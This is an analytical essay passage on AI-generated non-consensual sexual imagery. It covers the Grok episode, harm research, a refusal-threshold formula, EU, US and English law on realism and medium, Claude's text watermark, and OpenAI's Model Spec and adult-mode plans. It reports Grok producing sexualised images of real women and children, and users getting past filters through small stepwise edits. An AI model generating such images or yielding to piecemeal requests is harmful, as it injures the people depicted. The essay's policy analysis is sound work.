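The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, so the true number could be lower, and some of the images the Center counted may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

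These rates were high enough to justify switching off the whole feature. If a quarter of the sexualised images of women lacked consent, the chance that any given Grok image was one of those made without consent would be 0.41 × 0.25, or about 0.103, just over the cut-off of 0.10 from the earlier examples. A company that couldn't yet separate abusive requests from harmless ones would have done better to refuse them all until it could.

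### The restrictions

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. But a paywall reduces p only if paying users are less likely to make abusive requests, and nothing suggests that they are.

The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues also found that the restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images, had found that people were using the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

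Fontana and colleagues studied Grok's public account after these changes. They collected about 2 million conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed the roughly 50,000 in which Grok made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexual images of real people made without consent. After human annotators checked the model's work, the researchers estimated the number at about 1,500, or 3 percent of the conversations analysed.

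The fall from 41 percent to 3 percent overstates the effect of the restrictions. The *Times* counted any sexualised picture of a woman, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user asked for such an image of a real person and Grok complied. At 3 percent, p for an average image is well under the cut-off, so by then a ban on all image editing would have been excessive. But the average hides the requests that matter, because p is about zero when a user asks for a brighter sky and close to 1 when a user asks for a stranger's dress to be made transparent.

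Many requests were less blatant than that. Users asked for a more revealing picture in 60 percent of the abusive conversations and for a sexualised outfit, such as the bunny suit in the paper's title, in 54 percent. Others asked for a new pose, a different camera angle or larger body parts. Users often requested these edits in small steps, and a filter that checked each step separately might pass them all. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that assess the whole conversation.

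Changing the clothes in a photograph also has legitimate uses, such as seeing how a jacket would look on you. The system can't verify consent, but X has some evidence of it because it has a record of who posted the photograph. A request to undress the person in somebody else's post is far more suspicious than a request to edit your own picture. How closely the result resembles a photograph adds almost nothing to this judgement.

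### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided three weeks later that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, which left only the company that runs X under investigation. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties over illegal content and had not reached a finding. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

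The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 and had not reached a decision by the start of December. European law requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports on these risks and found that none assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because Grok was either part of X or closely related to it.

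Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI (by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence) and other Musk companies on 23 November. Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most major developers use and misled people about the January restrictions (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Both states rely on consumer protection law, so the courts could decide whether the companies deceived their customers without deciding how strict an image generator should be.

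The company's protections have also failed when users said that the subjects had not consented. A Reuters investigation found that Grok still produced sexualised images in such cases, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The developer did not need to estimate p in those cases.

### What happens to victims

These counts don't measure how the images Grok made affected people. Fontana and colleagues cite a study in which the legal scholar Clare McGlynn and others interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which includes real photographs as well as fakes. The harm included isolation, ruptured relationships and a feeling of existential threat, as well as immediate distress. The study is good evidence that this abuse can seriously disrupt someone's life, but it can't show whether a fake does as much damage as a real photograph.

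The Vibes' *AI deepfake blackmail online abuse expose growing digital sexual violence crisis* (2026) describes a survivor whose images spread widely. Strangers harassed her, and the experience had a lasting effect on how she saw herself. She came to think of it as sexual abuse only years later, after meeting other survivors.

Victims of sexual deepfakes may play down the harm done to them. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia. Participants generally agreed that sexual deepfakes were harmful, but often minimized the harm in their own case. According to Culture Reframed's summary of the study, also titled *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, perpetrators did this to justify themselves and victims did it to cope. A survey that asks victims how badly they were hurt could therefore underestimate the harm. Still, some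 victims who say they weren't much hurt are presumably right. The study can't show how common either reaction is, because a recruitment company found all 25 participants.

The problem predates the current generators. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, 14 percent of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain said somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. About 8 percent admitted doing this to someone else.

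Flynn and colleagues also note reports of sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls and female teachers in Australia, Europe, Britain and the United States. At a school, almost everyone who sees the picture knows the victim, and she has to face them the next day. Proving that the picture is fake may not help her much if the other pupils already knew it was.

### Which harms need realism

Sexual images can hurt people in several ways, and only one of them, creating a false belief, clearly depends on realism. For example, a woman could lose her job if her employer thinks she posed for a pornographic picture. People who saw Grok's image in the original thread on X could often tell it was fake from the request above it, but people who received a copy elsewhere might not know.

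A sexual image made without consent can harm the person it depicts even if it fools no one. On 5 January, a woman told Grok to delete a sexualised image of her, writing, "I didn't give you my permission." She objected to the lack of consent, so her complaint would have been just as valid if the image had been badly made.

Most Americans seem to agree with her. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos. Respondents thought a pornographic deepfake was just as wrong when it was labelled as fictional, but they thought other deepfakes were much less wrong with a label. A label could therefore be enough for a fake video of a politician in a meeting but not for a sexual video of the same politician. The survey measured public opinion rather than victims' experiences, so it is better evidence about whether these videos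 are wrong than about how much distress they cause.

**Recognition by others** depends on likeness rather than realism, as it does with a cloned voice. A cartoonist can make a senator recognisable in six lines. Recognition is also a problem for private individuals, who made up 23 percent of the people targeted in the conversations that Fontana and colleagues studied, compared with 24 percent for celebrities. About 81 percent of targets looked like women.

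**Endless copying** doesn't depend on realism either, and victims have good reason to fear that an image will come back. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. After X removed a post, people could still open the image through a direct link. In an earlier experiment on X, which Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported test posts as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When they complained of copyright infringement instead, X removed the posts quickly.

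### A deepfake, a drawing, a voice and a story

Suppose four users each ask for sexual material about the same real woman, who hasn't agreed to any of it. The first asks for a photorealistic picture with a visible "AI-generated" label, the second for a recognisable drawing, the third for a recording in a clone of her voice, and the fourth for a written story.

| Request | Could people think it happened? | Could people recognise her? |
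|---|---|---|
| Labelled deepfake | Yes, if someone crops out the label | Yes |
| Drawing | Hardly | Yes, if the likeness is good or a caption names her |
| Cloned voice | Yes | Yes, by people who know her voice |
| Written story | Yes, if it reads as a true account | Only if it names or clearly describes her |

All four depict her sexually without her consent, and people can copy all four.

Labelling a sexual deepfake as fake helps the woman shown in it the least. The label might save her job if her employer reads it, but the public considers the image just as wrong with a label as without one. A developer should refuse to produce a labelled image for the same reasons as an unlabelled one.

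A limit based on realism fails most clearly for the drawing, since a user who couldn't get a photograph could ask for a cartoon instead. The drawing is probably less harmful because nobody will take it for evidence, but a lower H doesn't raise the cut-off much when B is close to zero. With a B of 0.1 and an H of 3, the cut-off is 0.1/3.1, or about 0.03, and p for a sexual drawing of a classmate is surely higher than that. Political cartoons are different because a cartoonist who draws a vain president naked is usually mocking his vanity, and such satire has value.

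Someone who hears a fake recording of a woman has little to go on besides her voice. A stranger wouldn't know whose voice it was without a name attached, but her family and colleagues would, and they may be the people she least wants to hear it. People in the experiments with presidential speeches were worse at judging synthetic audio than video, so a fake recording might be harder to disown than a fake video. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, notes that New South Wales has made it an offence to create intimate audio of a person without consent, as well as intimate images. A robotic voice that says her name but doesn't sound like her would be closer to the written story.

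The story is the hardest of the four cases because its harm depends largely on whether the user keeps it private. If he posts it under her full name as a true account of last weekend, it can deceive people, identify her and keep turning up online, much as a picture would.

A direct comparison of these four would answer much of this question. The Grok studies counted only images. The closest evidence comes from Kugler and Pace, whose participants thought a defamatory deepfake was more harmful than a defamatory written story. That supports a stricter rule for the deepfake. But defamation does harm by making people believe something false, and a recording is clearly more convincing than a paragraph. The gap may be smaller when the harm lies in the sexual depiction itself.

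### Written harassment

Written sexual harassment can also do serious harm. A woman who gets a hundred messages describing what a stranger wants to do to her may be afraid to leave her house, even if no one has made a sexual image of her. An AI system can write those messages in seconds, each naming her street, and a developer that restricts only images would not prevent this.

The usual reply is that images are harder to rebut and harder to forget than text. The experiments on political denials give some support to the claim about rebuttal, since denials generally worked better against transcripts than against videos. But those politicians were denying real embarrassments, and the videos were not sexual. Also, if a victim convinces everyone that a sexual deepfake is fake, that corrects only the false belief that it is real.

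The claim about memory has less support. The experiments with gruesome evidence and traumatic accounts gave mixed results, and none of the material was sexual. The participants were also bystanders, and a victim may remember a threatening message for longer than any stranger remembers her picture.

The better reason to be more lenient with text is that it has far more legitimate uses. A woman describing what her attacker did to her, a reporter covering the allegation and a lawyer drafting the complaint are all writing sexual material about a real person without his consent. A system that refused all such text would fail the people the rule should protect. Hardly anyone has a comparable need for a synthetic sexual picture of someone who hasn't agreed to it.

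A developer can therefore have its system refuse almost every request for the pictures, but with text it has to consider what the user is trying to do. The system should also refuse to write the story if the user wants to send it to the woman it describes or publish it as fact under her name.

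## How laws divide outputs by medium and by realism

Legislatures have already had to decide which of those four requests the law should cover: the labelled deepfake, the drawing, the cloned voice or the written story. Most of their rules depend on both medium and realism. The European Union's AI Act has one rule that treats all four media alike and another that treats text separately.

### Marks and labels in the EU

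Article 50 of the Act requires companies to tell people when AI is involved, but it doesn't ban any content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this requirement, though they don't bind the courts.

A company that provides a system for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the outputs in a form software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. This applies to cartoons as well as photorealistic videos. The guidelines exempt source code, single words and light editing, and they count translation as light editing.

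"Deployers", the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must visibly label deepfake images, audio and video. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

| Version of the bribe story | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic image, audio or video | Yes | Yes |
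| Cartoon | Yes | Probably not |
| Written story that nobody has checked | Yes | Yes |
| Written story that an editor has checked | Yes | No |

Under the Act, an image, recording or video is a deepfake if it resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, so an invented person who could plausibly exist qualifies. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't qualify, and even a flawless video of a senator riding a dragon wouldn't. The test therefore depends on both realism and credibility. The guidelines say that photorealism makes an image more likely to be a deepfake but "alone is not determinative".

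The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sums up the question as whether a reasonable viewer might think that what is shown could be real. The guidelines are stricter when the audience is likely to include children or elderly people, because content that would fool them may be enough. Evidently satirical or artistic deepfakes still need a disclosure, but a deployer can place it where it doesn't spoil the work.

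The exception for edited text doesn't extend to deepfakes, so an editor who approves a fake video must still label it. This distinction makes sense because an editor can check whether a bribe described in a written story took place, but a fake video of the bribe isn't a recording of it even if the bribe happened. For text, the Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and check the facts, and running a spell-checker doesn't count. If an AI rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

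The labelling rule for text leaves out many messages. Those sent to one person or a small closed group don't count as "published", so a scammer's flirtatious chat needs no visible label. A separate duty requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is already obvious. This may help someone who would otherwise be fooled by a chatbot posing as a human receptionist.

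A picture of text is also hard to classify. The guidelines define text as characters that people can read and an image as a static visual representation, so a forged receipt could be both. If the forger presents it as a photograph, it may count as a deepfake of an object, but the same words in a plain email can't be a deepfake.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their outputs. Fines for failing to comply can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission published a final code of practice on 10 June to help companies meet the duties. The code is voluntary, but the Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic,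 Google, Meta and Microsoft.

### The dispute over watermarks in text

Images and text need different kinds of mark to show that an AI made them. A program can attach a signed note to an image file, but a note attached to a document is lost when someone copies the text into an email, so a mark on text has to be in the words themselves.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes one way to watermark text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and the choice normally depends on a random number. With the watermark, it depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anybody with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good choice, so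 the watermark can't affect it. The watermark is therefore weaker in computer code and lists of facts.

Some invented numbers show why short texts are also a problem. Suppose a detector scores each word between 0 and 1, and the scores average 0.50 in ordinary text and 0.55 in marked text, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Over n words, the number of standard errors by which marked text should exceed the ordinary average is:

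**0.05 × √n / 0.29**

The figure is 0.8 for a 20-word comment, which ordinary text often reaches by chance, and 3.4 for a 400-word essay, which only about one ordinary essay in 3,000 would reach. A school system that checked a million honest essays would still get about 300 false matches.

The announcement annoyed many of Claude's users. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for people who wanted to cheat. But he worries that because a watermark shows only whether a writer used AI, not how, people hostile to AI can accuse writers who used it sensibly. He adds that Anthropic went further than the code requires, since text that a model merely cleaned up or translated doesn't have to be marked. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. It also applies the watermark worldwide because,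 it says, it has no durable way to limit it by region, which Masnick finds hard to believe.

He blames the EU more than Anthropic, because he thinks the law targets deepfakes and that deepfakes have not turned out to be much of a problem. His view of deepfakes fits the 2024 elections but not the Hong Kong video call or the sexual images on X. However, a watermark in text wouldn't have prevented either. If lawmakers were mainly afraid of fake recordings, that is a poor reason to watermark text.

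A better reason to mark AI-generated text is that people are worse at recognising it than AI-generated images, so they learn more from a mark. Marks might also help expose the fake crowds of commenters that some disinformation experts fear. One 20-word comment is too short to test for a mark, but a platform that suspected 20 accounts of working together could test their comments as a single 400-word text.

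The legal scholar Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, defends Anthropic's approach as a good-faith attempt to comply. She argues that Article 50 exists to alert readers that AI may have generated or altered a text, not to establish who wrote it. The Act exempts standard editing from the marking duty, but it doesn't forbid companies from marking edited text anyway. Still, she doubts labelling laws in general, because unscrupulous people will evade them while ordinary people comply. One developer has already released a tool that he said could remove Claude's watermark. She also fears that platforms will treat a mark, or the lack of one, as evidence that a text is deceptive.

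It therefore matters who can use the detector. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, access in early December 2026 was limited to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some businesses, with plans to expand. A fact-checker can treat a match as one clue among several, but a teacher or publisher who treats it as proof may do the harm that Masnick predicts. The text watermark will then have hurt honest writers more than liars, who can rewrite the text or use a model without a watermark.

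### The EU's ban on realistic intimate images

The EU has gone beyond labels for one kind of output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban certain AI systems that make "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

The law applies to a company that intends its system to make such material, or whose system lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly be used to make it. A developer of a general image generator therefore doesn't break the law just because a user gets one bad picture past its filters. This standard for the whole system makes more sense than judging each output alone, because a company can measure how often its safeguards fail.

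Under the regulation, an output is "realistic" if the system depicts the person's face, voice or body in a credible real-life manner, even if the setting isn't believable or the body doesn't match the person's actual body. A photorealistic nude of a real woman on the moon would count, although it might not be a deepfake under Article 50. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies don't count.

The ban also does not cover pictures that show no intimate parts and no sexual activity, even if they are perfectly realistic and made without consent. It therefore probably excludes many of the bikini pictures that users requested from Grok.

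### "Indistinguishable" in American law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law enacted in May 2025, uses a stricter test of realism. It defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". Publishing a digital forgery of an adult without consent carries a sentence of up to two years in prison. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

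The words "as a whole" should prevent a defendant from escaping liability because of a small flaw, such as one warped finger. Labels are harder to resolve. If somebody prints "AI-generated" across the corner of an otherwise perfect fake, a defence lawyer can argue that a reasonable viewer would distinguish it from an authentic picture. A prosecutor can reply that the picture is the same with or without the label. Judging by Kugler and Pace's survey on labels, the public would probably side with the prosecutor.

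The two laws would treat the four requests from the last section as follows, assuming they all involve explicit material about a real adult who hasn't consented.

| Request | EU ban | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled deepfake | Covered | Arguable |
| Cartoonish drawing | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloned voice | Covered | Not covered |
| Written story | Not covered | Not covered |

They also apply to different people. The EU ban is aimed mostly at companies that provide AI systems, while the American offence is aimed at anyone who publishes or threatens to publish the forgery. Laws also differ on private use, much as the philosophers do. The American offence doesn't cover someone who makes a fake and keeps it, or someone who only looks at it. But according to Bailie, England and Wales have made it an offence to create an intimate image without consent, and in South Korea possessing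 or watching a sexual deepfake can bring up to three years in prison.

### Virtual children and written obscenity

American courts considered realistic synthetic images long before current AI. In 1996, Congress extended the ban on child pornography to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexual conduct, even if no child was involved in making it. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

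The Court had earlier allowed governments to ban child pornography because making it requires the abuse of a child. The majority said that a purely computer-generated image has no such victim, and that the law's wording was broad enough to threaten films with adult actors, such as versions of *Romeo and Juliet*. The government replied that abusers might use virtual images to seduce children, and that the images might encourage abuse. The majority thought this link too indirect to justify a ban.

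The government also argued that realistic virtual images would make real ones harder to prosecute. The majority answered that a government can't ban lawful speech just to make unlawful speech easier to suppress. The majority also doubted that real images would have much of a market if safe substitutes looked identical. If that were right, greater realism would reduce harm. But the argument leaves out the children in the real pictures, whom the police may have more trouble finding among thousands of convincing fakes. The argument also doesn't apply to pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and the Court left the separate ban on those in place.

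Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. It replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", meaning that an ordinary person would conclude that the picture showed an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A second offence covers those, mainly if they are obscene, and doesn't require that the child shown exist. The maximum sentence for distributing them is 20 years, the same as for realistic images. Realism therefore affects what a prosecutor has to prove more than it affects the maximum sentence.

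In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court held that words alone can be legally obscene. The owner of an adult bookshop in Los Angeles had sold a police officer a book with a plain cover and no pictures. The Court noted that it had never distinguished between media when it put obscenity outside constitutional protection. It sent the case back so that the state court could apply the new test from *Miller v. California*, decided the same day. That test asks whether a work appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

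*Kaplan* is the clearest legal precedent for applying one threshold to every medium. The third part of the test will still protect more text than images, because a novel about abuse has more ways to show serious value than a single picture does.

### Photographs and drawings in English law

England and Wales have separate offences for images of children that look like photographs and images that don't. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as later amended, covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Making or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph carries up to 10 years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five, the same maximum sentences as for real photographs. Bailie notes that Northern Ireland's law on images of children also uses the term.

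The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images of children, with a maximum sentence of three years. A pseudo-photograph need only be indecent to be illegal, but a drawing must be pornographic, must be either obscene or grossly offensive, and must either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or show a listed sexual act. Anyone who publishes such a drawing may also break the general law on obscene publications, which covers text as well and carries up to five years.

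English law treats realism as a matter of degree. A less realistic image must meet a stricter test to be illegal, and the offence carries a lower sentence. This fits the evidence on sexual images better than ignoring drawings altogether, because a recognisable drawing of a child can also hurt that child.

The distinction between photographs and drawings in English law also depends partly on how an image was made. Since 2008, a tracing of an indecent photograph has counted as a photograph, even if it looks like a line drawing. Parliament was worried about people who traced real abuse images to evade the law. An AI tool that turns a photograph into a cartoon does something similar, so a developer that exempted every cartoon would be more lenient than English law.

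### Proving that a fake is fake

A New Hampshire jury has acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, Sandle (2026) uses the case to ask how anyone can prove that content is AI-generated when it looks almost exactly like reality. This problem is real, but the verdict doesn't establish that it decided the case, because juries don't give reasons.

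A law against realistic fakes can require a prosecutor to prove both that viewers would take the item for real and that it isn't real. As generators improve, it gets easier to prove that an item looks real and harder to prove that it isn't. Someone charged over a perfect fake could claim that it is genuine, which is the liar's dividend in reverse, and jurors probably couldn't tell just by looking at it.

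Prosecutors might have other evidence, such as the defendant's prompts, the original photograph, a watermark or a witness who was with the victim at the time. This evidence concerns how the fake was made or where the people in it were, so it doesn't become weaker as fakes look more realistic. It may be missing, though, if the defendant ran a model at home and deleted the files.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem of proving whether an image is real by making both real and fake images illegal. English prosecutors don't have to establish whether an indecent image of a child is a photograph or a pseudo-photograph, because the sentence is the same. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers both authentic and forged intimate images, although the two offences require slightly different proof. Congress used another method in 2003, when it gave defendants a defence if they could prove that no actual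 child was involved in making the image. Justice Thomas had suggested something like this in *Ashcroft*, in case technology one day made it impossible to prove that the children in pictures were real.

None of this works for a fake video of a politician taking a bribe. A genuine video of the same act is lawful and valuable, so the state can't ban both, and requiring a journalist to prove that her footage is real would help corrupt politicians. So the prosecution has to prove that the video is false. A realism test will therefore become hardest to enforce against fake political events, where it seemed most useful. It will remain workable for sexual images, where realism matters less.

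Unlike a court, a developer knows whether its own system made an image, so it needs to ask only whether people would believe the image is real.

### What lawmakers knew about the harm

Legislators often act before anyone has measured a harm, and courts sometimes let them. In *Kaplan*, the Supreme Court said that states need not wait for data from experts before controlling the sale of obscene material. When the British government consulted on the offence for drawings in 2007, it admitted that it knew of no research on whether such images lead people to abuse children. Police and child welfare groups believed that the images reinforce harmful attitudes, which may be right, and the government relied on their judgement.

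When the US Congress passed its 2003 law, it found no substantial evidence that anyone was trading child abuse images made without real children. It passed the law because defendants were claiming that their images might be virtual, and it expected technology to make that claim plausible soon. The technology did so about 20 years later.

The EU had more evidence, because victims had described lasting damage and the Grok episode had shown how many images one product could generate in a few days. The figures in the public debate were less reliable. Euronews (2026) reported that women and girls make up 99 percent of deepfake victims, a higher share than in the later study of Grok. Both figures suggest that women are the main victims, but the share clearly depends on which material researchers examine.

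The ban wasn't in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. The Council and the Parliament, the EU's two legislative bodies, added versions of it in March 2026. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, supported a ban because existing EU law mainly addressed the platforms that spread such images rather than the companies whose systems make them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the new bans and used the wrong procedure.

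Evidence that the images cause harm doesn't show that the line should be drawn at realism. The regulation's stated reason for covering only realistic depictions is to keep its interference with free expression proportionate. That reason concerns the value of drawings, not how much they hurt the people in them, and it doesn't imply that cartoons are harmless. A developer that copied the line into its own policy would be adopting a limit on what the state may ban. Private companies can refuse more than that, and a company that wants to protect the person in the picture has reason to.

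Article 50 also rests on the assumption that people will make better decisions if they know an output is artificial. This is plausible for a fake video of a speech but doubtful for an intimate image or a persuasive chatbot. The TAKE IT DOWN Act relies less on such general assumptions. For a forgery of an adult, the prosecutor must show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. A court can assess harm after publication, when the victim can testify, but a developer has to decide before the image exists.

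## How AI developers set rules for text, images, audio and video

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models not to generate erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, or extreme gore, except where the context makes it appropriate, as in science, history, news or art. The rule covers text, visual content and audio, including "erotic or violent visceral noises". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to this rule.

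On paper, OpenAI's Model Spec limits erotica and gore by topic and context, and an explicit paragraph is as unacceptable as an explicit picture. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes only the model, while usage policies, monitoring and enforcement apply to the product as a whole. Some of those other rules do depend on the medium. For example, an OpenAI policy for images and videos that mentions the 4o image generator forbids users to edit a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent, whereas users need no such consent to edit an article about a politician.

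### What the Model Spec allows users to transform

OpenAI's Model Spec makes an exception for content that users supply themselves. A model may translate, summarise or correct the grammar of a text it would have refused to write, as long as it adds nothing objectionable. OpenAI reasons that transforming material the user already has creates very little extra risk.

That reasoning works well for text, but much less well when the output is in a different medium from the input. Suppose a user pastes in an explicit story about a real woman. Correcting the story adds almost nothing to it. A picture of the scene has to add her face, her body and everything else the writer left out, and it can do harm that the story couldn't. The exception shouldn't cover the picture, because OpenAI also tells models not to fill in missing parts of disallowed content. A recording of the story adds little if the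 voice is neutral, but a great deal if it is a clone of the woman's.

Editing a photograph can cause harm even though the medium stays the same. When users asked Grok to undress women in photographs they had supplied or found, the harm came entirely from what Grok added.

### An adult mode for text only

OpenAI gives each rule in the Spec a level of authority. Users and developers can't override the rule on erotica, but it ranks below the "root" rules, which nothing can override. OpenAI therefore seems to have left itself room to relax the rule in a particular product. It said in the Spec that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in "age-appropriate contexts" while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes.

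In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He replied to the backlash by saying, "We are not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026 the plan had narrowed to allow only text chats at launch, with erotic images, voice and video still off-limits, the *Wall Street Journal* reported (cited in The Decoder, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson described the permitted text as smut rather than pornography (Engadget, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, 2026).

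The press reports don't quote OpenAI's reason for allowing erotic text but not other erotic media. *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* (Tangermann, 2026) presents the restriction as an effort to keep non-consensual sexual images off the platform. This is plausible, since the Grok scandal was only two months old. An erotic story about invented characters wrongs nobody, but a photorealistic image may show a real person, especially if the user supplied a photograph of somebody he knows. If OpenAI couldn't reliably tell invented people from real ones, excluding all erotic images was a crude but effective way to protect real people.

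Limiting adult mode to text did not address the other objections to it. OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight researchers and experts, unanimously opposed the plan in January. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find ways to use it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". These warnings were about conversation, which OpenAI kept in the plan. Staff were also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenarios and sexual material about children, and they would still have had to solve that problem for a text-only launch.

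OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour. At one point, the system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, which would be about 12 million of the around 100 million users under 18 each week. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

The 12 percent is the share of minors whom the system took for adults, whereas p, the probability of harm in the formula for refusing, depends on the share of people with access who are minors. Suppose ChatGPT also had 700 million adult users and the system correctly recognised 90 percent of them. Minors would then make up 12 million of the 642 million people with access, or about 1.9 percent. If minors and adults were equally likely to ask for erotica, and every minor who did so came to harm, p would be 0.019. That is well below a cut-off of 0.10.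 But if the harm to a minor were 99 times the benefit to an adult, the cut-off would be 0.01 and OpenAI should keep the feature off. The decision therefore depends heavily on how harmful erotica is to a 15-year-old, which the error rate doesn't measure.

The system would mistake the same teenagers for adults whether they asked for text or images, so its error rate would justify treating the two differently only if erotic pictures harmed teenagers more than erotic conversations did. The advisers feared emotional attachment, which a conversation seems more likely to produce than a picture.

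OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode in early March, saying it had higher priorities, and put it on hold indefinitely on 26 March. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company first wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. Some employees had questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought it risked the company's reputation for too little commercial gain. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok's illegal images of children had alarmed investors. That scandal apparently helped to stop adult mode, even though adult mode would not have produced images.

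Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 adult mode had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI's text-only plan therefore indicates where the company was prepared to set a limit, but not how well that limit would have worked.

### Why OpenAI loosened its image rules

OpenAI had become more permissive about images a year before it shelved adult mode. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), published the week ChatGPT got the 4o image generator. She calls images "uniquely powerful and visceral" and says they can delight and shock people more than anything else, cross language barriers and instantly make a complicated idea clear. Her team therefore felt a heavier responsibility in setting the rules than it had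 for other launches.

Her argument does not by itself support a stricter limit for images, because she lists their benefits as well as their dangers. In the formula for refusing, a B of 1 and an H of 9 give a cut-off of 0.10. If pictures are twice as powerful as text for both good and ill, B becomes 2, H becomes 18 and the cut-off is still 0.10. Vividness justifies a stricter limit only where it increases harm proportionally more than benefit, as it probably does for a gory picture that somebody comes across by accident but not for a diagram of the heart.

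Jang gives three reasons for moving away from blanket refusals:

- Employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what other people may create, and users always turn out to have good uses that the employees hadn't imagined.
- People weigh small everyday pleasures against hypothetical disasters, and the pleasures lose. Her example is a better tool for making memes, which someone could also use to hurt people.
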